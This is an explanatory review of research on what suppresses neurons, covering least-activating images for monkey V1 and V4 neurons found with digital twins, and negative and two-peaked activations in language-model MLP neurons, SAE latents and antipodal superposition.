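A monkey can look at about 7,500 to 15,000 different images in a recording session, which is too few to find the images that activate each neuron most and least. The researchers therefore trained a digital twin, a neural network that predicts how each recorded neuron responds to an image, and used its predictions to search for those images.

For V4, they started with a ResNet-50 already trained on photographs and kept its weights fixed. For each neuron, the twin takes the network's mid-level features at the neuron's receptive field, which is the part of the visual scene that the neuron responds to. It computes a weighted sum $z$ of those features and converts it into a predicted response:

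$$g(z) = \begin{cases} z + 1 & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ e^{z} & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

The researchers fit only the weights and the location of the receptive field to the recordings. $g$ is always positive, so the twin never predicts a negative firing rate, and always increasing, so the lowest-ranked images don't tie as they would after ReLU. The V1 twin is similar, but the researchers also adjusted its underlying network to fit the recordings.

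The researchers kept only neurons whose predicted responses to new images correlated above 0.4 with the recorded responses. This left 443 neurons in V1 but only 205 in V4, about half of those recorded there. A reviewer for eLife, the journal that published the study and its reviews, thought this cast doubt on the V4 results. The researchers replied that V4 neurons are harder to predict and that they had left out the badly predicted ones. This protects the results for the remaining neurons from bad predictions, but the excluded V4 neurons could behave differently.

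Karantzas and colleagues then ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twins and ranked them for each neuron. They also optimized images from noise to raise or lower the predicted response. In both cases they masked each image to the receptive field and rescaled it to a fixed norm:

$$x \leftarrow c\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert_2}$$

The constant $c$ was the same for every image shown to a given area's twin. Without this step, a photograph could rank low just because it was faint.

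Some neurons responded strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest, so their responses were highly skewed. Others responded both above and below their baseline, and these neurons tended to have higher baselines. The researchers looked for suppressing features only in neurons with a skewness below 2, which were 315 of the 443 in V1 and 168 of the 205 in V4. They acknowledge that skewness varies continuously and that they chose the cutoff for convenience.

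### What the least activating images have in common

The least activating images of V1 neurons showed clear patterns. Some contained edges at right angles to the neuron's preferred orientation, as textbook accounts would predict, but others differed from the preferred pattern in spatial frequency, phase or texture, often several at once. Simulations of the two classic types of V1 cell did not match the recorded neurons. A simulated simple cell, which computes a weighted sum of pixels, was least active on its preferred pattern with light and dark shifted. The least activating images of a simulated complex cell, which pools over such shifts, had nothing in common with one another.

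In V4, the suppressing patterns were more complex, such as particular contours, textures and combinations of colors. The researchers checked their consistency with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of image similarity. For every V4 neuron they analyzed, and for 281 of the 315 V1 neurons, the ten least activating images resembled one another more than they resembled random images. The most activating images were about equally consistent, so the least activating images share features of their own and don't just lack the ones that excite the neuron.

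They also tested whether the suppressing feature affects a neuron's responses to ordinary images. For each V4 neuron, they predicted the twin's response to an image from that image's similarity to the neuron's most and least activating images. This explained 23% of the variance for the less skewed neurons and 13% for the highly skewed ones. Replacing the least activating image with a random one made the predictions worse for the first group but hardly changed them for the second. The suppressing feature therefore matters for the less skewed neurons, but the two similarities leave most of the variance unexplained in both groups.

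Twins of 999 neurons from three visual areas in eight mice gave similar results, although the suppressing features themselves differed from those in monkeys.

### Tests in living animals

All of these images came from a search of the twins, and a twin can be wrong about images unlike those it was trained on. Karantzas and colleagues tested their twins against the animals' recorded responses to images held out from training, 75 in V1 and 150 in V4. For neurons with low skewness, the image that the twin ranked lowest had produced a recorded response below baseline. For highly skewed neurons, the lowest-ranked image could fall almost anywhere in the recorded ranking. The least activating images from the large search also ranked near the bottom in a second, separately trained twin, but the researchers didn't show those images to the monkeys.

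In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) recorded V4 neurons in two macaques and trained networks to predict the neurons' responses. They used these networks to search 500,000 photographs for each neuron's most and least activating images. In the next recording session, they showed the monkeys these images among hundreds of random photographs. A typical neuron's response to its predicted least activating images was at about the 5th percentile of its responses to random photographs, and its response to its predicted most activating images was above the 98th.

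The least activating images also lowered firing below its level during the blank screen that followed each image. This is the best evidence that the suppression is real. The size of the drop is uncertain because the comparison used the tenth of a second right after the image, when a neuron released from suppression might briefly fire more than usual, and because an electrode may have picked up several neurons at once. Photographs suppressed the real neurons more strongly than optimized images did, which is another reason to prefer photographs when studying what least activates a neuron.

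Gondur and colleagues then asked people to predict which of two images would produce the larger response in a model of a V4 neuron. Some participants first saw the neuron's most activating images, some its least activating images, some both and some neither. Those who saw both did best, and those who saw only one kind did about as well as those who saw neither. The researchers repeated the task with units from ResNet-50. They again tested the least activating images alone, which earlier experiments on artificial units had not done. For these units, people did as well with the most activating images alone as with both kinds, and worse with only the least activating ones. People therefore seem to learn more from the least activating images of a V4 neuron than from those of an artificial unit, although the experiment covered only ten neurons and ten units.

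The low end of the response range also carries information that could be useful to the rest of the brain. When Gondur and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize objects from the V4 models' responses, it needed about 2.5 times as many neurons to reach the same accuracy if they cut off everything below a threshold. Removing half of a signal is bound to lose some information, but with the same cut to ResNet-50's pre-activations, the classifier needed only 1.6 times as many units. The low end therefore appears more informative in V4 than in the artificial network.

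### Describing both ends in words

If a suppressing feature is specific, it should be possible to describe it. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tried to describe these features for 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons, using the same kind of twins and the same monkey data. Several of them also worked on the dual-feature study, so the two studies aren't independent.

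The researchers screened 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and took the 15 most activating and 15 least activating for each neuron, using the least activating ones only for neurons with a skewness below 2. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a detailed caption for each photograph and then summarized what the captions in each group had in common. To test a summary, Gemini turned it into 15 prompts, and an image generator produced new pictures from them. The researchers made versions of each picture by rotating it by any angle and shifting and rescaling it slightly. They kept the version with the most extreme predicted response and compared that response with the neuron's predicted responses to the ImageNet photographs. As a control, they made the same adjustments to random photographs.

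| Area and target | Neurons reaching it with described images | Neurons reaching it with random images |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions worked as well for suppression as for excitation in V4, but they often failed for suppression in V1. To explain this, Lad and colleagues suggest that a V1 neuron may have many different suppressing patterns that one description can't cover, and that both language and image generators are poor at specifying exact orientations and spatial frequencies.

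The test measured responses only in the twins. The photographs, the network inside the V4 twin, and the models that wrote the captions and made the pictures draw on much of the same training data, so their results could agree because of features that matter less to the monkey. Random photographs are also a fairly easy comparison. A harder one would use pictures generated from other neurons' suppressing descriptions, which would show whether each description is specific to its neuron or whether one kind of picture suppresses most neurons.

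Like the dual-feature study, this one gave every screened photograph the same norm. This does not ensure that differences in response reflect features and not contrast, although Lad and colleagues write that it does. For example, an image whose contrast is all in stripes too fine for a neuron to detect is practically blank to that neuron, even though its norm is the same as any other image's. An eLife reviewer pointed out that equal norms fully control for contrast only if neurons respond linearly, and Karantzas and colleagues then conceded that contrast might still contribute, particularly to suppression.

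### Specific suppression or general gain control

Neuroscientists have long described inhibition in the visual cortex as a broadly tuned gain control, which turns a neuron's response down when the neurons around it are active, whatever features they respond to. In a simple version, the firing rate of neuron $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{B_i + E_i}{1 + \sum_j w_{ij} E_j}$$

where $B_i$ is its baseline, $E_i$ is how much the image excites it, and $w_{ij}$ is how strongly the excitation of neuron $j$ turns it down. Broad gain control means that all the weights $w_{ij}$ are equal. It explains why responses level off as contrast increases, and why adding a second pattern to an image often weakens the response to the first.

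Broad gain control can also push a neuron below its baseline. If $B_i$ is 20 spikes per second, the image doesn't excite the neuron, and the sum in the denominator is 1, then the neuron fires at 10 spikes per second. So a drop below baseline doesn't by itself show that a specific feature suppresses the neuron. Comparing images with equal norms doesn't rule out gain control either, because two such images can excite the surrounding neurons by very different amounts.

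The two accounts imply different things about which images suppress which neurons. With equal weights, the denominator is the same for every neuron, so the least activating images of most neurons would come from the same group of images, those that strongly excite the whole population. Gondur and colleagues measured 34 properties of the images, such as contrast, color and edge orientation. Individual neurons' most and least activating images differed a lot in these properties, but the differences nearly vanished when averaged over all neurons. A property that suppressed one neuron was about as likely to excite another. This is hard to explain with equal weights, and it also differs from the deep layers of InceptionV1, where many units shared the same minimizing images.

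What excites a V4 neuron seems to predict almost nothing about what suppresses it. Gondur and colleagues found that neurons with similar preferred features shared hardly more suppressing features than randomly shuffled pairs did. The dual-feature study also found no consistent opposition between preferred and suppressing features, although its researchers judged this by eye. Minimizing images for the late layers of artificial networks looked arbitrary because they, too, had no visible relationship to what excites the units. The V4 results show that a suppressing feature can be consistent and have a measurable effect without being the opposite of what excites the neuron.

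Gain control can account for specific suppression if the weights in its formula are unequal. Karantzas and colleagues suggest this interpretation and cite earlier modeling in which unequal weights emerged from making neurons' responses to natural images less redundant. They also cite a reconstruction of over 1,300 neurons in mouse visual cortex, in which inhibitory neurons connected selectively to particular types of cell. This makes specific inhibition anatomically plausible, but it doesn't identify the connections through which any of the features suppress neurons. A model with a free weight for every pair of neurons can fit many different patterns, so it explains less than the broad version unless something independent fixes the weights.

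One eLife reviewer objected that tuned suppression was already well known and doubted that "dual-feature selectivity" was a major conceptual advance. Earlier experiments had shown tuned suppression, most famously in V1, where a grating at right angles to a neuron's preferred one weakens its response. The newer work adds evidence of how common this suppression is among neurons with raised baselines and how varied the suppressing features are.

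Nobody knows yet whether inhibition causes the drops in firing. A neuron's firing rate also falls below baseline if the neuron loses some of the excitation that normally keeps it firing, and spike counts look the same in both cases. Measuring the excitatory and inhibitory currents that enter a neuron while the animal views the images that activate that neuron least would distinguish the two causes.

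## Negative values and two-peaked responses in language-model neurons

Some neurons in the visual cortex fire above their baseline for one set of features and below it for another. A language-model neuron could similarly take high values on one kind of token and low values on another. To check whether a neuron's response is bimodal, we can run the model on a large amount of text and look for two peaks in a histogram of the neuron's values. The histogram should show pre-activations, because the narrow negative range of GELU and SiLU can merge peaks that were separate before the activation function.

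A list of top examples can't reveal a second peak. Gerstner and Schütze, for instance, searched 20 million tokens for each neuron's strongest activations. If a tenth of those tokens fell into a neuron's upper peak, the top 20 would all come from the highest end of a peak containing two million tokens. Adding the bottom 20 would help, but the two lists still wouldn't show whether the tokens form one group or two, because a histogram with a single peak also has a top and a bottom.

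### Measuring the shape of a histogram

Nobody can look at hundreds of thousands of histograms, so researchers use summary statistics to find the unusual ones. Let $y$ be a neuron's values after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The skew is the average of $y^3$ and measures how lopsided the histogram is. The excess kurtosis is the average of $y^4$ minus 3 and is high when a few values are extreme. Both are zero for a Gaussian. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values would have to move to turn the histogram into a Gaussian. In its simplest form, we sort the $N$ values, sort $N$ values $g$ from a standard Gaussian, and average the differences:

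$$W = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| y_{(i)} - g_{(i)} \right|$$

Four made-up histograms show what these statistics can and can't detect:

| Histogram | Peaks | Skew | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal peaks at -1 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.4 | 2 | 0 | -1.5 |
| 95% of values around 0 and 5% around -6, each with standard deviation 1 | 2 | -2.1 | 6.0 |
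| Exponential distribution with its long tail to the left | 1 | -2.0 | 6.0 |

Skew doesn't distinguish two equal peaks from a Gaussian. Kurtosis does, but its sign depends on whether the peaks are similar in size. The last two rows have almost the same skew and kurtosis, although only one of them has two peaks. The Wasserstein distance is above zero for every row except the Gaussian, so we can use it to find all the unusual shapes, but we still have to look at the histogram to see which ones are bimodal.

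Researchers who search for a bimodal direction, instead of testing a given neuron, can also find one in data that contains no groups. *On the Convergence Rate of Gaussianization with Random Rotations* (2023) took 60,000 samples of pure Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions and adjusted a direction until the projections resembled the two equal peaks in the table. The distance to that shape fell from 0.1 for a random direction to 0.03 for the adjusted one. This risk is lower for neurons because training fixes their directions before anyone looks at the histogram.

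### Wasserstein neurons

Kong and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to find neurons that might use their negative values. They ran Wikipedia text through several models and measured the distance for each neuron's pre-activations. In the Pythia models, which use GELU, the pre-activation is the neuron's only weighted sum. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, which use SwiGLU, it is the weighted sum that goes into the gate. The neurons with the largest distances, usually the top 1% of each layer, are called Wasserstein neurons.

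These neurons also tend to give very different values to similar inputs. To measure this, the researchers took random pairs of inputs, divided the difference between the neuron's two values by the distance between the inputs (after normalizing both), and averaged the ratios. They call neurons with a high average "entangled." In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the top 1% of neurons by this measure with the top 1% by Wasserstein distance. The neurons on both lists made up 67% to 83% of the neurons on either. The overlap between Wasserstein distance and skew was only 24% to 53%, and between Wasserstein distance and kurtosis 8% to 28%. The kurtosis list probably differs more because kurtosis raises each value to the fourth power, so a few extreme tokens can dominate it.

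The histograms differ between activation functions. In Kong and colleagues' examples from OPT-1.3B, a ReLU model, the main peak is roughly Gaussian and below zero, with mild extra peaks on the positive side. In Pythia 1.4B, the main peak is near zero and the extra peaks are more pronounced on the negative side. We would expect this if networks develop structure only where it can affect later layers. But the two models also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the activation function.

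Negative activations might help a network distinguish tokens, as one Pythia neuron illustrates. From 1,000 random pairs of tokens, the researchers picked the ten that the neuron separated most relative to their similarity as inputs. Most of these pairs involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both tokens had negative pre-activations, one much lower than the other. GELU maps the lower value to almost zero and leaves the other clearly below zero, so the tokens remain distinguishable in later layers, though their outputs differ by at most 0.17.

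Pairs with two negative values are common in Pythia 1.4B, where they make up at least 30% of the pairs that entangled neurons separate most in every layer but one. They are less common in Llama 3.1 8B, where most of the strongly separated pairs have one positive and one negative value. The newer model therefore seems to rely less on differences within the negative range, though it uses them more in its early layers than in its later ones.

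### Clamping the negative side

To test whether the models need these negative values, Kong and colleagues clamped them. For each selected neuron, they replaced the pre-activation $a$ with

$$a' = \max(a, 0)$$

and left positive values alone. This makes the neuron output zero whenever its pre-activation is negative, as ReLU would.

Clamping the most entangled 2% of neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Qwen3 8B needed 5%. Clamping the same number of random neurons did far less damage. To match the damage from the most entangled 1%, the researchers had to clamp the least entangled 20% of neurons in Qwen3, about 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

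They then compared these two interventions on ten benchmarks. BLiMP and TSE pair a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The other eight test science, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | Top 1% clamped | Matched control |
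|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| | Average of the other eight | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| | Average of the other eight | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| | Average of the other eight | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

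In Llama and Mistral, clamping the Wasserstein neurons reduced TSE scores almost to chance, while the control left them intact but did more harm on the other benchmarks. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than a drop in grammar alone, because a general loss of ability would lower scores on every benchmark. The pattern is much weaker in Qwen3, where the Wasserstein clamp still hurt grammar more than the control did, but the two had nearly the same effect on the other eight benchmarks.

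TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, is an exception. In Llama, clamping the Wasserstein neurons lowered the score from 45.2 to 39.8, while the control lowered it to 42.9. That 3.1-point gap alone could be chance, since each score is uncertain by about 1.5 points. But the Wasserstein clamp also did worse than the control in Mistral and Qwen3, where the control raised the score. The neurons may therefore contribute to something besides grammar.

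Other results also support the link with grammar. Compared with the control, the Wasserstein clamp made Llama worse at predicting determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, but not nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The early layers mattered most. Clamping the top 1% in only the first four layers raised the error rate by 20% on sentences with words like "ever", which usually need a negative context. The researchers also clamped the same neurons in Pythia 1.4B at different stages of training, and the clamp harmed grammar more as those neurons' histograms became less Gaussian.

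### How far the grammar result goes

The control matches the overall damage, but only by clamping 20 to 50 times as many neurons. Factual knowledge is probably spread over many neurons, so clamping half of a layer could damage knowledge more than grammar, regardless of what the clamp does to each neuron. The comparison with random neurons avoids this problem, but clamping them barely affected anything, so we can't tell which abilities would suffer if it did. A more informative control would be another small group of neurons that cause as much damage when clamped as the Wasserstein neurons do.

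Clamping negative activations to zero erases the differences between them, but it also changes their average. Suppose a neuron's activation is -0.15 on one word and -0.03 on another. Clamping erases the difference of 0.12 and shifts the average from -0.09 to zero, and later layers may depend on that average. Replacing both values with -0.09 would remove only the difference. If grammar still suffered, we could conclude that the model uses the negative range to distinguish words. Until someone runs this test, we know that the models need these negative values, but not how they use them.

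Kong and colleagues point out a related problem. Clamping did more harm in layers where many pairs have two negative values, but the clamp sets both values to zero in exactly those pairs and leaves other pairs at least partly separate, so they treat the correlation as only suggestive. To address the concern, they flipped the sign of the negative activations instead of removing them. With the top 2% of neurons flipped, perplexity rose from 6.5 to 2,277, which shows that the sign matters. Flipping did more harm than clamping, which is less surprising because turning -0.2 into 0.2 changes the activation twice as much as turning it into zero. Flipping also gives later layers values that the neuron would never normally produce on those inputs.

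Zeroing the positive values of the Wasserstein neurons did more harm than zeroing the negative ones. The negative values of these neurons matter much more than researchers had assumed, but the positive values still carry most of the information.

### Four sign combinations in a gated neuron

In Llama, Mistral and Qwen3, the clamp acted only on the gate, but the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation also depends on its second weighted sum, the linear input:

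| Gate $x_{\text{gate}}$ | Linear input $x_{\text{in}}$ | $\text{SiLU}(x_{\text{gate}})$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +4 | 1.76 | +7.0 |
| +2 | -4 | 1.76 | -7.0 |
| -1.28 | +4 | -0.28 | -1.1 |
| -1.28 | -4 | -0.28 | +1.1 |

SiLU reaches its minimum at a gate of -1.28, so the last two rows show the largest activations a negative gate can produce with these linear inputs. The clamp removes the activations of -1.1 and +1.1 but leaves the -7.0 unchanged, because large negative activations need an open gate. The grammar result in the gated models is about small activations of either sign, not the effects of large negative ones.

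Whether a neuron can reach large negative activations depends on the angle between its two input weight vectors. If they are identical, both sums equal the same number $x$ (ignoring bias terms), and the activation is

$$\text{SiLU}(x) \cdot x = x^2 \sigma(x)$$

which is never negative. If the vectors are exactly opposite, the activation is never positive. If they are at right angles, an open gate says little about the sign of the linear input, and both signs are possible. Gerstner and Schütze found that the two vectors are nearly at right angles for most neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, which they consider representative of the 12 gated models they studied. Most gated neurons therefore have two usable ends.

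The ends are often unequal, however. Gerstner and Schütze examined six neurons in the last layers of the language model OLMo-7B. In four of them, the largest positive activation was five to six times the size of the largest negative one. A fifth was more balanced. In the sixth, the negative end was larger, at -6.1 against 2.7, and was also the interpretable one. This neuron raises the probability of "when" if its activation is strongly negative, for example after "at" in sentences that call for "at once". Its top-activating examples show only the weaker end, so reading them alone would miss what the neuron mainly does.

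Another of the six neurons can make "again" more likely when its gate value is slightly negative. Its output vector points away from "again", so a negative activation promotes the word. On the word "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate value is slightly negative and the linear input is positive, as in the third row of the table, which produces a small negative activation. Gerstner and Schütze believe this is the first demonstration that negative values of SiLU can play a crucial role in a transformer. The example is clear, but they didn't ablate the neuron to see how much the prediction depended on it.

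The sign of a gated neuron's activation is partly a convention, which complicates any count of negative activations, including counts used to compare models before and after safety training.

### Describing each sign separately

If both positive and negative activations of a gated neuron can matter, an automated description should cover both. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the AI research lab Transluce did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, they collected the text excerpts with the most positive activations and those with the most negative. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each set. A second model tried to predict the neuron's activations from each description, and the researchers kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations.

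On 100 randomly chosen neurons, with one sign for each, the automated descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. The scoring used mostly extreme examples, so a good score means that a description captures one end well, but is little evidence of how well it captures the middle of the range. Choi and colleagues note that neurons that matter for a particular behavior sometimes have more moderate activations.

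The two ends of one of their neurons look like opposites. Its most negative excerpts mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive ones mention the East Coast and things described as "eastern". One positive excerpt is about skiing in the eastern Sierra, in California, so the positive end may respond partly to the word "eastern" and not just to the region.

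*NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language models to split a neuron's explanation into separate meanings. This helps when unrelated inputs activate the same neuron, but the method starts from high-activation examples, so it may find several meanings for the neuron's highest activations and none for its lowest.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start from the weights instead. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector $w$ by the unembedding matrix $U$ gives one score per token in the vocabulary, and these scores are often a jumble of several concepts. Their method, ROTATE, looks for a nearby vector $v$ that concentrates on a few tokens by minimizing

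$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, the second keeps $v$ close to the original weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The method runs the search 50 times and, after each run, masks the tokens that stood out. The resulting vectors are called vocabulary channels. The kurtosis is measured over the tokens in the vocabulary, not over the neuron's values on text, so a high value doesn't mean that the neuron's response is bimodal.

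To check the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write sentences that did or didn't match the description. For 46% to 71% of the descriptions, depending on the model and layer, the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. The same was true for 33% to 49% of descriptions based on SAE latents and 17% to 25% of random ones.

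The researchers then combined the channels into separate descriptions of each neuron's positive and negative activations. They sorted the channels of the linear input between the two by the sign of each channel's skew over the vocabulary. In a preliminary comparison on 20 neurons, a language model judged which description best explained an activation. For positive activations, the positive description won 78% of its comparisons, and a description that combined all the channels won 35%. For negative activations, the negative description won 58% and the combined one won 38%. This is the most direct evidence that describing the signs separately helps, but the sample is small.

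Their final descriptions also beat those of Choi and colleagues, most clearly on moderately strong activations, where they won 63% to 69% of comparisons. We would expect this from a method that doesn't depend on extreme examples. The study's other baseline, which used top-activating examples together with vocabulary scores, may have been weaker than necessary, because for negative activations the researchers chose a version that had won fewer preliminary comparisons than a simpler one.

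### How the two ends relate

The two ends of a neuron always have opposite effects, because the neuron multiplies the same output vector by a positive or a negative number. Whether they respond to opposite inputs is a separate question, and the examples so far vary:

| Neuron | Positive end | Negative end | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Choi and colleagues | The East Coast and things called "eastern" | The Pacific Northwest | Roughly opposite |
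| Gemma-2-2B-it, from Avrahamy and colleagues | Technical text about negation, minus signs and comparisons | Delays, such as "it wasn't until 1817" | Mostly unrelated |
| OLMo-7B, from Gerstner and Schütze | Places where "meanwhile" or "instead" comes next | Strongest examples have no obvious theme | One end unclear |

The Gemma neuron shows how unrelated inputs can activate the same neuron. Its gate has one channel for words like "negative" and another for words like "until", so either kind of text can open it. The linear input then determines the activation's sign, and it was positive for the text about negation and negative for the text about delays. The signs fit this explanation, but Avrahamy and colleagues' gate and linear values don't multiply to their reported activations, so the account is only approximate. When its activation is negative, the neuron promotes words such as "wasn't",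 "until" and "wait". Even here, whether the inputs are unrelated is a matter of judgment, since "wasn't" is itself a negation.

The structure of gated neurons suggests that the two ends of their activation range should often be related. Large positive and large negative activations both need an open gate, so if the gate detects a single concept, both ends will involve that concept and differ only in the linear input. For example, a gate that detects American places, combined with a linear input that separates east from west, would produce a neuron like the one in Llama. If the gate detects several concepts, the ends can be unrelated.

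Nobody has counted how often each case occurs. Choi and colleagues write that the two ends are "often related" but give no figure. Gerstner and Schütze report that the end with the larger activations is often the more interpretable one, but they chose their six neurons because they expected them to be easy to interpret. Researchers could make a first estimate from the descriptions that Choi and colleagues generated for both ends of every neuron in the model. They could sample a few hundred pairs, discard those with low scores, and have people judge whether the descriptions in each remaining pair are opposite, related in some other way, or unrelated.

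## Features that point in opposite directions

One neuron in Gemma-2-2B has its most positive activations on text about negation and its most negative on text about delays. Such a pairing may be an accident of the neuron's weights, but it can also store information efficiently. A network with more features than dimensions can put two unrelated features at opposite ends of one direction and lose very little information if they are rarely active together.

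### Why a network might store features this way

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list, with a ReLU at the output. When most features were zero on most inputs, the networks stored them in superposition and often gave two features opposite directions.

The smallest example has two features, $a$ and $b$, and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and when active it takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An antipodal code stores the difference between the features and reads each one from its own side of zero:

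$$h = a - b, \qquad \hat{a} = \text{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat{b} = \text{ReLU}(-h)$$

If only $a$ is active, then $h = a$. The readout for $a$ is correct, and so is the readout for $b$, because ReLU turns $-a$ into zero. Errors occur only when both features are active. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.2$, the network stores 0.5 and reads out 0.5 and 0, so it gets each feature wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. If $m$ is the smaller value, the two squared errors add up to $2m^2$. For two uniform values, $m$ has density $2(1-m)$, so the average of $m^2$ is

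$$\int_0^1 m^2 \cdot 2(1-m)\, dm = \frac{1}{6}$$

Both features are active with probability $p^2$, which makes the expected squared error $p^2 \cdot 2 \cdot \frac{1}{6} = p^2/3$.

The network could instead use its only dimension for $a$ and drop $b$. It would then reconstruct $a$ perfectly. If it always outputs zero for $b$, the expected squared error is $p/3$. If it always outputs the mean of $b$, which is $p/2$, the error falls to the variance of $b$, $p/3 - p^2/4$.

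| $p$ | Antipodal code | Drop $b$, guess zero | Drop $b$, guess the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.267 | 0.107 |

The antipodal code has lower error than guessing zero for every $p$ below 1. It has lower error than guessing the mean when $p^2/3 < p/3 - p^2/4$, which simplifies to $p < 4/7$. A small positive bias in the antipodal readout would lower its error and raise this threshold somewhat. For rare features with $p = 0.01$, dropping a feature produces about a hundred times as much error as storing it opposite another one.

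This calculation depends only on how often the features are active together, not on what they mean. If they are never active together, the antipodal code has no error. Hot and cold may rarely occur together, but the same is true of most pairs of rare, unrelated features. The larger toy networks usually arranged features in antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity, and features that tended not to occur together were especially likely to be paired this way.

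The code works because the readout discards negative values. If the network stored $a + b$ instead, the readout for $b$ would also respond to every $a$. A component that reads the direction linearly gets $a - b$ and can't separate the two features either. The toy networks show that storing two features in opposite directions adds little error when a nonlinear readout follows, but they don't show how often language models do this.

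### What the negative end can mean

The inputs with the lowest projection onto a direction may share the semantic opposite of whatever lies at the top, they may share an unrelated feature, or they may only lack the feature at the top. These three cases can look alike in a list of examples, but they make different predictions:

| At the negative end | Lowest-projection inputs | Effect of subtracting more and more of the direction |
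|---|---|---|
| Absence | Resemble ordinary inputs without the feature | The feature disappears, then the output degrades without a theme |
| Unrelated feature | Share something unrelated to the top end | The feature disappears, then the unrelated one appears |
| Semantic opposite | Share the opposite property | The feature disappears, then its opposite appears |

To check whether the negative end represents a feature at all, we can compare the lowest-ranked inputs with inputs from the middle of the ranking. If people can't tell the two groups apart, there is probably no feature there. A long tail or a second peak at the bottom of the histogram, as in the two-peaked neurons, is evidence that there is one. To tell whether that feature is the opposite of the one at the top or unrelated to it, we can ask someone to describe the lowest-ranked inputs without seeing the highest-ranked ones, because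 a person who knows that the top end is about heat will be tempted to find something cold at the bottom.

The descriptions then need a causal test, such as subtracting the direction on text that contains neither feature and checking whether the output moves toward what the lowest-activating inputs share. It isn't enough to show that adding and subtracting the direction have opposite effects on the logits. A network's response to small steps is approximately linear, so this is true of any direction.

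The three cases matter most for steering, in which researchers change a model's behavior by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations. A negative multiple is supposed to suppress the feature. In the antipodal code above, if $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0$, subtracting 0.6 from $h$ removes $a$. Subtracting 1.0 gives $h = -0.4$, which has the same effect on the rest of the network as $b = 0.4$. Subtracting 0.6 at every token is worse, because most tokens contain neither feature and would now appear to contain $b$. Setting $h$ to zero avoids this but also deletes $b$ wherever it was active. The safest way to suppress $a$ in such a code is to set positive values of $h$ to zero and leave negative values unchanged.

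Researchers use negative values in practice. One standard test of SAEs measures how well they help remove knowledge about dangerous biology from a model. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) describes the test as setting the relevant latents to negative values whenever they activate. An ordinary SAE latent never takes a negative value during training, so its top-activating examples don't indicate what the model will do when the latent is negative. Similarly, an MLP output vector that points away from toxic language might promote politeness, something unrelated or nothing in particular.

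### Why ordinary SAEs use two latents for one line

Since the latents in most SAEs can't be negative, each can move the reconstruction only one way along its direction. If the model's activations vary both ways along a line, the SAE can use a second latent with the opposite direction. Zhu and colleagues describe this as fragmentation, because the SAE splits one signed quantity into two features that look separate.

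Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many such pairs among dense latents, which they define as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. To measure how close each latent comes to having an exact opposite, they defined an antipodality score. If $e_i$ is the vector of encoder weights that latent $i$ uses to read the activations and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, the score is

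$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\, \cos(e_i, e_j)\, \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If another latent is nearly opposite in both respects, both cosines are close to -1 and the score is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that the highest scores all came from opposites.

Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the score rose with how often a latent was active. The pattern held in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and in two common types of SAE, TopK and JumpReLU. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active on each token, while JumpReLU sets a latent to zero when its value is below a threshold learned for that latent.

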